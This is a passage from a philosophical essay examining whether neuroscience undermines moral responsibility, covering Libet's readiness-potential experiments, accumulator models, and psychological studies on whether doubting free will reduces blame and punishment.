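It is easier to judge such arguments after separating the claims they combine. Moore (2011), in *Responsible Choices, Desert-Based Legal Institutions, and the Challenges of Contemporary Neuroscience*, distinguishes four challenges: that people are merely machines, that brain states they don't control cause their choices, that their choices don't cause their actions, and that they lack direct and reliable knowledge of the mental states that do. Since the idea that people are machines and the idea that brain states cause their choices both concern the physical causes of action, three possible findings need separate treatment:

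| Possible finding | What it would threaten |
|---|---|
| Every act has physical causes | Nothing that determinism doesn't already threaten |
| Intentions and reasons do no work | The idea that actions show good or ill will |
| People often misjudge their own reasons | Particular judgments about who is to blame, and for what |

### Every act has physical causes

Morse replies that the law's idea of a person is psychological. Courts want to know whether a defendant acted intentionally and was able to be rational, and they can't determine either from the existence of a mechanism. Schleim thinks the same is true of everyday blame and excuses.

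One objection is that this only describes the questions people ask, while Greene and Cohen want to know whether those questions are enough. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, thinks Greene and Cohen are unfair to Morse, because Morse has long argued that the morality behind the law doesn't presuppose free will either. Kolber (2013), in *The Neurolaw Revolution*, finds that neither side has yet defended its position persuasively.

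Moore's own reply is a form of compatibilism. List (2023), in *Mechanical Choices*, an article named after the book by Moore that it criticises, explains his test for whether someone could have done otherwise. Applied to Daniel, it has two parts:

- If Daniel had chosen to keep quiet, he would have kept quiet.
- If he had wanted to badly enough, he would have chosen to keep quiet.

The second part deals with people such as severe addicts, who might abstain if they chose to but can't bring themselves to make that choice. Daniel can pass both parts in a deterministic world.

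Christian List objects that Daniel could pass these tests even if it had been impossible for him to keep quiet, to choose to, or to want to. If determinism is true, Daniel would have wanted to keep quiet only if the universe had begun differently or something had broken the laws of nature. Moore could reply, as Strawson did late in life, that people who ask whether Daniel could have kept quiet are thinking only of particular obstacles. Pereboom would say that people who talk this way overlook something that matters to what a person deserves.

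List thinks we can have more than Moore offers. He argues that choices are really open at the level of agents even if the brain is deterministic. Suppose that just before Daniel speaks, his brain could be in state *a* or state *b*. Both amount to the same psychological state, in which he is tempted to tell the story and remembers his promise. The physical laws say:

*a* → he talks

*b* → he keeps quiet

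Each brain state has only one possible future, but the psychological state has two. List concludes that a system can be deterministic when we describe it in terms of neurons and indeterministic when we describe it in terms of beliefs and choices.

A critic will say that Daniel was in state *a*, so the second future seems open only because the psychological description omits this. In reply, List argues that it is arbitrary to treat only the lower level as real, since nobody thinks ecosystems or institutions are less real than electrons. He adds that the social sciences have to assume that people have open choices. To explain why someone kept an appointment, for example, we have to suppose that she could have missed it and had reasons not to.

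This last step is doubtful. A traveller may weigh up two roads and take the coastal one, not knowing that a landslide has blocked the other. To explain her choice, we need to know that she thought both roads were open, but this belief need not be true.

The case of Mr Puppet is also a problem for List. At the level of psychology, Mr Puppet had options too, and he acted on his own beliefs and desires. List must either accept that Mr Puppet was free or say what else freedom requires. If he says Mr Puppet was free, his position is no easier to believe than McKenna's. List doesn't use his account to defend retribution. He rejects retribution on other grounds and favours restoration and rehabilitation.

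Morse, Moore and List all assume that what people think and want makes a difference to what they do. Neuroscience could do more to undermine responsibility if it showed this to be false.

### Libet's clock

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983). The analysis covered five students, who watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, and the researchers encouraged them to let the urge come without planning. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements, and the researchers averaged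 the recordings over 40 movements at a time.

On average, the build-up began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge when the students reported no planning, and about 800 milliseconds before it when they had planned some of the movements. Because such reports can be inaccurate, the researchers also checked how well the students could use the clock by having them time faint pulses to the hand. The researchers concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

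Many people took this to mean that conscious intentions come too late to cause anything. Suppose that were true of Daniel's remark, and that his concern for Ruth, or lack of it, also had no influence on what he said. Resenting him for the remark would then be as misplaced as resenting him for a sneeze, because his words would not show how much he cared about her.

Libet himself didn't go so far, because he thought people could still consciously veto a movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it. Schleim cites a later experiment in which people cancelled a movement in response to a stop signal as late as about 200 milliseconds before it was due. But this doesn't settle whether the veto also begins unconsciously.

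### What the build-up may be

A more radical reply is that the build-up was never a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, suggested that it comes largely from random background activity. They used an accumulator model, in which a person moves when activity crosses a threshold, and from moment to moment

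change in activity = steady push − leak × current activity + random noise.

The instruction to move at some point gives the activity a weak push that brings it fairly close to the threshold. The leak keeps pulling it back until a random fluctuation takes it across.

The steady climb in the recordings could then result from how researchers average them. They line up the recordings by the moment of movement, so each one ends when activity had crossed the threshold. Since activity drifts gradually, it was usually fairly high just beforehand too. The average will therefore rise towards the movement even if nothing in the brain was preparing for it a second earlier. Similar fluctuations that didn't reach the threshold are left out of the average.

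Schurger and colleagues fitted the model to how long people waited before moving, and the same settings also reproduced the shape of the build-up. They then tested a prediction by interrupting people with clicks at random times and asking them to press a button as fast as they could. The fastest responses tended to follow a build-up that had begun before the click, although nobody could have predicted the click. The researchers suggest that the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds beforehand. People in their experiment reported the urge at roughly that time, so on this account awareness doesn't lag behind the commitment.

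Schurger and colleagues said they had shown only that the build-up could be random activity, not that it is. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, points out that even on their model the build-up comes before awareness and may help to predict the movement. That is true, but something can help to predict a decision without making it, as dark clouds help to predict that someone will take an umbrella.

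More recent work favours the random-activity view without settling the matter. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked people to press a key whenever they liked, but to hold back if they heard a tone and say whether they had been preparing to move. In the 20 people they analysed, the early build-up was no larger before a "yes" than before a "no". A clear build-up appeared only when the tone came too late for people to stop. Earlier studies that linked the build-up to awareness may have mixed these trials with those in which people could still stop. Of the models the researchers tried, only one based on random accumulation reproduced the results, and it had to assume that people judge whether they were preparing from their brain activity just after the tone. Schurger worked on both studies, and Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge that other scientists still dispute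 what the build-up is.

By late 2026 several reviews and papers had moved away from the sceptical reading of Libet. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, published in November, treats that reading as an early misinterpretation. But *Action fluency and conscious intention*, from August, notes that researchers still don't agree on a definition of volition.

### Do reasons make a difference?

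Even if Libet's first interpretation were right, it would show little about Daniel. Libet designed the task so that the students would have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, but resentment usually concerns acts that people had reasons for and against. *The performance of mind*, a paper from January 2026, points out that the participants had already decided to move before the build-up began, and that at most they became aware late of exactly when they would do it. They flexed their wrists because they had understood the instructions and agreed to follow them, so the experiment itself depends on intentions having effects.

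The law professor John Humbach nevertheless argues that mental states almost certainly don't cause behavior, and that punishment may need to change if offenders deserve it only because their mental states caused their crimes. If he is right, Morse's reply fails, because it relies on people acting for reasons.

Humbach warns against inferring that one thing caused another merely because it came first. But we have better evidence than that for thinking that reasons affect what people do. If someone had whispered to Daniel that Ruth's manager was at the next table, he would probably have stopped talking. Changing what people believe often changes what they do, in ways that make sense given the new belief.

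Humbach could say that Daniel's brain state, rather than his belief, is what changes and causes his behavior. But the belief may simply be something his brain is doing, in which case the neurons aren't a rival cause. To show that the belief had no effect, a scientist would have to find that Daniel would have behaved the same way without it, or without whatever in his brain amounts to it.

### Do people know why they act?

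There is stronger evidence that people are often wrong about their reasons. Moore cites a 1977 paper by psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned the position.

Findings like this can change a particular judgment. Daniel may sincerely say that he mentioned Ruth's illness out of concern, when he mostly wanted the table's attention. If so, he is more to blame than he thinks. Another person may accept blame for a cruel motive they never had. Strawson already allowed for corrections of this kind.

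If people were wrong about their reasons nearly all the time, blame would work less well as a conversation, because asking "How could you?" would be less useful and apologies would be harder to trust. But this wouldn't mean that nobody shows ill will, because people can show contempt without knowing it, as Shoemaker's man in the cinema does.

### The discovery that would matter

Schleim thinks unconscious brain activity would threaten responsibility if it forced us to act in ways we couldn't consciously object to. This is nearly right, but it overstates the importance of consciousness. A man who interrupts women all day without noticing may be showing exactly the disregard that people resent.

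A Strawsonian should worry about a discovery that people's regard for each other, conscious or not, makes no difference to how they treat each other. Suppose that researchers changed what people knew, cared about and took to be reasons in many ordinary situations, and those people still acted the same way. Daniel, for example, would have told the story no matter how much he cared about Ruth. People would still explain what they did, but they would be making up the explanations afterwards.

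In that case "He was pushed" would be close to the truth about everyone. People already accept this plea, and it doesn't depend on anyone being abnormal, so Strawson could not reply that it can't apply to everybody. People might be unable to stop resenting each other, but that wouldn't help, because their actions would no longer show the will that resentment responds to. Someone who holds the explanatory claim has as much reason to worry as anyone else, because the standards of the practice that is supposed to make people responsible would excuse everyone.

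Neither Libet's experiment nor the later work comes close to showing that no one is responsible, and ordinary life is full of evidence against it, because people respond to reasons. For example, they lower their voices when they notice a sleeping child, and most would not do so for a doll.

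## Do people blame less when behaviour is explained mechanically?

Neuroscience might lead people to blame each other less even if it gives them no good reason to. Strawson predicted that no theory would make people give up the reactive attitudes, while Greene and Cohen predicted that learning about the brain would weaken people's wish to see offenders suffer. Both could be right, since someone might go on resenting her friends while becoming less supportive of long prison sentences. Psychologists have mostly tested the prediction about punishment, because it is easier to ask participants to sentence an imaginary criminal than to study a friendship.

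In a typical experiment, some people read an argument that free will is an illusion and others read something unrelated. Both groups then judge the same wrongdoer. Researchers often report the difference between the groups as Cohen's *d*:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much answers vary within the groups. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and a *d* of 0.8 is large.

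### Sentencing a man who is no longer dangerous

*Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) reported four studies that seemed to support Greene and Cohen's prediction. (Joshua Greene worked on both papers.) The first surveyed 244 Americans online. People who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of punishing criminals because they deserve it, with a standardised coefficient of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship. Belief in free will was almost unrelated to support for punishment that benefits society. Greene and Cohen would expect this, because they think only deserved punishment requires a freedom that science threatens.

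The researchers then tried to change people's beliefs about free will. They gave each of 46 students one of two passages from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage rejects free will and describes people as mechanisms, and the other has nothing to do with free will. As imaginary jurors, the students then sentenced a man who had beaten someone to death. The researchers told them that he would first spend two years in a treatment programme that was almost certain to stop him reoffending, and that keeping him locked up afterwards would deter nobody. That left hardly any reason to send him to prison except that he deserved it. Students who had read the attack on free will chose about five years on average, and the others chose about ten (*d* = 0.82).

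In the next study, 88 students read popular-science articles. Some read about brain-imaging research that seemed to separate people's movements from their conscious intentions, and others read about nuclear power and headache remedies. None of the articles mentioned free will. The students who had read about the brain gave the same violent man a shorter sentence (*d* = 0.45). They also thought him less blameworthy, though still highly blameworthy, rating him 5.48 out of 7 compared with the other students' 6.03 (*d* = 0.52).

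Finally, the researchers questioned students on the first and last days of a ten-week neuroscience course. The 34 students' average sentence fell from 3.41 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.44). On a geography course it fell from 3.32 to 3.08, which was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two classes' changes was far from significant (p = 0.64), so these results do not show that neuroscience made the difference. Neuroscience students who felt they had learned more about the brain did become more lenient, although their grades made no difference.

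The large effect of Crick's passage on sentencing is also odd. When the researchers tried the same passages on other people, belief in free will changed by only about 0.36 standard deviations, judging by the test statistic they report. If the passage affects sentences by weakening that belief, it should not affect sentences more than twice as much as it affects the belief. Both figures are rough, because the researchers measured the belief with a single question and had only 46 students sentence the offender. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that 0.82 is too high.

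### A choice and a roll of a die

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, looked for the same effects in larger groups and didn't find them. In their first study, 1,080 people online rewrote 15 statements in their own words. Some rewrote deterministic claims, such as that brain activity determines all behaviour, while others rewrote neutral facts about things like the oceans. The first group agreed less that they had free will, scoring 67 out of 100 compared with 83 for the others (*d* = 0.64).

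Many of the participants then learned that one worker had stolen 80 cents from another. Of these, 352 said how much they blamed the thief and 365 decided how much to fine him. What they had read made no significant difference to blame (*d* = 0.06) or to the fine (*d* = 0.13). The remaining participants had a chance to steal money themselves, and doubts about free will did not make them steal more. The study was large enough that an effect on blame or punishment much above 0.3 is unlikely. An 80-cent theft is much less serious than a killing, and people might fine a thief to deter him, a motive Shariff and colleagues had taken care to rule out. But deterrence can't explain why blame didn't change either.

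The researchers next tried six arguments on 275 people at a public beach in Rhode Island, including Crick's passage, an account of genes and environment, and a supercomputer that predicts what people will do. None of them changed how much people blamed a wrongdoer in a story, but even with the six groups pooled, the researchers could reliably have detected only an effect of about 0.4 or more. More revealingly, 92% of all participants, including those who had read an argument for free will or no argument at all, thought it "certainly correct" that the wrongdoer had the capacity for choice. Reading an argument against free will made no significant difference to that belief.

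In the third study, 191 students rewrote the same kinds of statements and then watched a video in which a woman gained ten dollars at her partner's expense. In one version she decided how much to take, and in the other a die roll determined the amount. This difference accounted for 27% of the variation in how much students blamed her and 16% in how much they punished her. The statements accounted for about 1% of each, which was not statistically significant. In the last study, 282 people read about an assault by a man whose ability to choose was impaired to a greater or lesser degree. The less able they thought he was to choose, the less they blamed him.

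Monroe and colleagues conclude that when people blame someone, they consider whether that particular person had a choice, rather than consulting a general belief about free will. That fits Strawson's account, in which every familiar plea is about a particular person. But the comparison in the video is rather uneven. A woman who takes ten dollars because of a die hasn't shown much disregard for her partner, so she has an ordinary excuse, which unsurprisingly affects blame more than a page of philosophy does. Pereboom could also say that the beachgoers failed to apply what they had read to the man in front of them.

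What people mean by free will may explain why they didn't. Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies of this question with 10,176 participants. They found that people, especially educated Americans, mostly mean the ability to choose in line with their goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people also think free will requires a soul or requires determinism to be false. Greene and Cohen's prediction assumes that people do believe in an uncaused self. If most people mean only the ability to choose in this way, they can read that the brain causes everything people do and see no reason to change their view of the thief.

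### Adding up the experiments

In 2022, Oliver Genschow, a social psychologist at the University of Cologne, and his colleagues published a meta-analysis of 145 experiments. More than 26,000 people took part, according to Nautilus' *Do We Have Free Will?*, which covered an early version. Of the experiments, 95 were unpublished, and including them matters because journals are more likely to publish positive results. The table gives some of the averages in *g*, a measure almost the same as *d*. A minus sign means that people scored lower after a message against free will.

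| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

The messages clearly changed what people said about free will, though not by much. On average people also punished a little less, but the interval includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. The interval excludes an average effect as large as the ones Shariff and colleagues found.

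Small experiments also tended to find bigger effects than large ones, which often happens when researchers leave small studies that found no effect unpublished. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, the effect on punishment fell to zero, although they warn that they had too few experiments for the correction to be reliable. The apparent effect on antisocial behaviour disappeared in the same way. This is reassuring, because some early experiments had suggested that people cheat more when they are told free will is an illusion.

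Genschow and colleagues report insufficient evidence of an effect, which isn't the same as showing that there is none. A single text may be too weak to change how people treat each other, and it may not even change their beliefs for long. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) is a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. In one experiment, the researchers made sure that participants did not connect later questions about free will with the session in which they had read the text, and found no effect over time. Participants in other experiments may have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

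### Belief in free will in 44 countries

Surveys give a different impression. In *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026) asked 8,917 people how far they agreed with statements such as "People have complete free will". They also had them read ten stories about minor wrongs and rate from 1 to 7 how much each wrongdoer deserved punishment. In one story, a driver dents a parked car and leaves without a note. In another, someone on holiday gets too much change when paying for parking and keeps it.

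People who believed more strongly in free will were more punitive. Within a country, a belief one standard deviation stronger went with a rating 0.11 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religion and politics. That difference is modest, and smaller than the one associated with the importance people gave to religion (0.18 points). Countries with stronger average belief were also more punitive, but the researchers advise caution because people in different countries may use the scales differently. They found no significant link between a country's average belief and its support for the death penalty, although they had figures for only 38 countries.

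This correlation is compatible with the experiments that found no effect on punishment. One reason is that something else may cause both attitudes. A strict upbringing, for instance, might teach a child both that people control their own lives and that wrongdoers should be punished. Walton and colleagues controlled for religion and politics, but they could not control for every possible common cause.

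The influence may also run the other way, from wanting to punish to believing in free will. *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?* reports studies in which moral outrage and the desire to punish were among the main reasons why people ascribed free will to someone who had acted immorally. If Ruth is furious with Daniel, she may insist that he acted freely because she wants to stay furious. However, Lam and Yeung note that attempts to replicate the broader claim, that people believe in free will because they want to hold others responsible, have given inconsistent results.

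It is also possible that belief in free will does make people slightly more punitive, and that the experiments could not have detected it. Suppose that the whole association within countries is causal. A typical text lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations, so it should lower the punishment rating by

0.29 × 0.11 ≈ 0.03 points

on the seven-point scale. To have a good chance of detecting so small a change, researchers would need something like 20,000 people in each group. That is more than took part in all 145 experiments put together, once we divide them into two groups. So the experiments count against a dramatic effect of the kind that Greene and Cohen hoped for, but they can't rule out an effect as small as the survey suggests. It would hardly matter to one defendant, though it might matter if opinion about free will changed greatly across a whole society.

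### When the brain seems to replace the person

In most of these experiments, people could disbelieve what they read or forget it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers also began testing, around 2000, whether ordinary people think free will is compatible with determinism. They typically ask people to suppose that determinism is true and then judge someone, so they don't have to convince anyone that it is true.

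In one of these experiments, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a supercomputer that can work out the whole future from the laws of nature and the state of the world. Before a man called Jeremy is born, it predicts that he will rob a bank on a certain day, and he does. About three-quarters of participants said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and slightly more said he was to blame.

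Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a more complicated result in 2007. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. When they asked one group of participants whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. They told another group about Bill, a man in the same universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72% said that he was fully morally responsible.

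These answers can't both be right, because if nobody in that universe is responsible, Bill isn't either. Perhaps people's anger at Bill makes them forget what they would otherwise accept. Shariff and colleagues mention a study in which people who believed more in free will were more punitive only when the offence was not especially upsetting, so strong feelings may keep people's beliefs about free will from affecting their judgments. But people may also need a particular case to see clearly what matters to them. Blakey (2017), in *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes toward Young Offenders?*, reviews this literature and concludes that people tend to still hold wrongdoers responsible for specific real-world acts, even when they must assume those acts were entirely caused.

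Nahmias offers another explanation, that many people misunderstand determinism. With Dylan Murray, he found that people who denied responsibility in a deterministic universe often also agreed that decisions there make no difference to what anyone does. In other words, they had confused determinism with bypassing, which it doesn't imply. David Rose and Nichols replied that people may instead start from the belief that a real decision can't be determined, and so conclude that nobody in such a universe really decides anything.

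Research on manipulation supports Nahmias's view that bypassing matters. As Monroe and colleagues report, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found in 2014 that people deny free will and responsibility to someone whose behaviour others control by manipulating her brain. Their judgments depended on whether they thought the manipulation had bypassed her ability to choose. Nahmias has also found that people are less willing to hold agents responsible when scientists explain decisions by chemical reactions in the brain rather than by thoughts, desires and plans, even if both explanations make the decisions equally inevitable.

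This suggests a different way to read the experiment with the popular-science articles. The articles told students that behaviour has causes in the brain, but they also described research in which conscious intentions seemed not to cause movements, much as many people took Libet to have shown. Students who believed them had some reason to blame the violent man less, because his intentions might not have caused what he did. So the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a mechanistic explanation in which a person's reasons help cause their behaviour, for example one in which remembering a promise helps stop someone from speaking.

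### Judges and theatregoers

People do seem to respond when the explanation is about a particular offender. In 2012 Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery published a study in which 181 American state judges sentenced an imaginary man with psychopathy for a violent attack. Judges who also read expert testimony about biological causes of his condition gave him just under 13 years on average, while the others gave him nearly 14. Blakey notes that the explanation reduced sentences even when the prosecution presented it as a reason for a harsher sentence.

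When Genschow and colleagues later gave professional judges a general argument against free will, the judges' belief in free will fell but their judgments did not change, whereas a biological account of one man's psychopathy had shortened sentences. A follower of Strawson might expect this difference, since the general argument applies equally to every defendant, while the account of psychopathy could suggest that the man lacks a capacity other people have. But a year off a sentence of nearly 14 years is only a small exemption. Judges may also have thought the man's condition made him more dangerous, which would favour a longer sentence.

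It is less clear that the judges who reduced the sentence were right to do so. They all knew that the man was a psychopath, and they could learn what causes psychopathy without learning anything new about what he could understand or control. Blakey describes a similar problem in mock trials, where people held a mentally ill defendant less responsible when the illness was described in terms of the brain rather than thinking. People also find psychological explanations more convincing when they include irrelevant neuroscience. Some of the leniency in these studies may therefore come from the language of brain science rather than anything it reveals about the offender.

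Blakey's own experiment took place at the National Theatre in London during the run of *Brainstorm*, a play about teenagers' brains. The play compares a teenager to a car without brakes, because the parts of the brain that make risks rewarding develop sooner than the parts used for self-control. Research assistants handed out questionnaires at random, to be answered either before or after the performance, and 728 people responded. The respondents read about Adam, aged either 14 or 44, who seriously assaults a stranger for insulting him and does the same again in each of the next two years.

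People who had seen the play rated the teenager's responsibility at 6.15 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.87 among those who had not seen it yet (*d* = 0.48). They did not rate the adult as less responsible. After the play, people also thought the teenager was less likely than the adult to be violent later in life, a view they had not held before it. They had learned that a teenager's brain would change, so they could blame him less without concluding that he would always be dangerous.

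The audience did not, however, generalise from the teenager to everyone. The adult's brain caused his behaviour too, but the play gave them no reason to think that his impulse control was unusually weak. Blakey acknowledges that no comparison group watched a play about teenagers that left out the brain, so the audience may simply have come to sympathise with young people. They had also chosen to buy tickets for a play on this subject.

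A wrongdoer's history can have a similar effect. Walton and colleagues describe a study by Gill and Cerce in which people learned about an office bully's difficult past. This made them think he had less control over how his character formed, and they became less eager to make him suffer. Watson found the same kind of hesitation in readers who learn about Robert Harris's childhood. These reactions suggest that people can be moved by Galen Strawson's point that we don't choose our own characters when they hear it about a particular person.

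### Resenting someone they know

Sentencing a stranger in a story is quite different from resenting a friend. A juror who gives a man five years instead of ten may feel nothing towards him, and loses nothing by being lenient. But Ruth will see Daniel at work on Monday, and she has to decide whether to trust him again.

Aaron Walton and Brock Bastian came closer to her situation by asking people about wrongs in their own lives. Walton describes two of their experiments in *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (Rationale, 2026). In one, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone. Those who then read arguments against free will forgave themselves more than those who read arguments for it. In the other, 262 people wrote about a time someone had hurt them, and the arguments against free will made them more forgiving and less hateful. In both experiments,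 people still said the person who had done the harm was responsible and at fault. Walton gives no effect sizes.

The University of Melbourne's *Memory, learning, personality and beliefs* makes clear that the comparison group in the self-forgiveness experiment read arguments for free will rather than a neutral text. So we can't tell how much doubting free will made people gentler and how much reading a defence of it made them harsher. But if the results hold up, people can become less hostile and still hold wrongdoers responsible. Lacey and Pickard ask clinicians to do much the same thing. Pereboom could welcome this too, although the participants still said the wrongdoer was at fault, and he would want to know whether they also thought the wrongdoer deserved to suffer for it.

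Doubts about free will might also weaken attitudes that people would rather keep. Experiments by MacKenzie et al. (2014) suggested that people feel less grateful to a benefactor when they believe less in free will. Genschow and colleagues had too few experiments on gratitude to say whether this effect is reliable. The question matters to Strawson's argument because he thought that resentment and gratitude belong to the same way of relating to people. If Ruth could stop resenting Daniel only by becoming less grateful to the friends who looked after her, she might reasonably prefer to keep both attitudes.

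None of these experiments tests what would happen if people were convinced that determinism is true or that nobody has free will. In the first study by Monroe and colleagues, people who had rewritten 15 deterministic statements still rated their agreement that they had free will at 67 out of 100. Strawson was talking about a settled conviction and a whole way of life, and Greene and Cohen about jurors who had grown up with detailed knowledge of the brain. To test either prediction properly, researchers would have to follow people who had held such beliefs for years and see how they behaved when a friend betrayed them.

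Even then, the results would not settle whether blame is justified. Suppose people who lost their belief in free will did stop resenting each other. They might have recognised that nobody deserves resentment, or they might have wrongly concluded that if people's choices have causes, those choices make no difference to what they do. If they went on resenting each other, Strawson could say that the attitude is too deeply rooted for a change of belief to remove, and Pereboom could say that people often fail to live by what they believe.

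Experiments can still help with the narrower question of why people already excuse someone who acts under hypnosis. Wallace and Pereboom disagree about this, and psychologists can test what people respond to in such cases. The evidence that people look for a capacity to choose, and excuse those whose choices someone else has bypassed, fits Wallace's account fairly well. But Pereboom objects that people treat Plum and an ordinary murderer differently although there is no relevant difference between them. If he is right, the fact that nearly everyone does this doesn't justify it.
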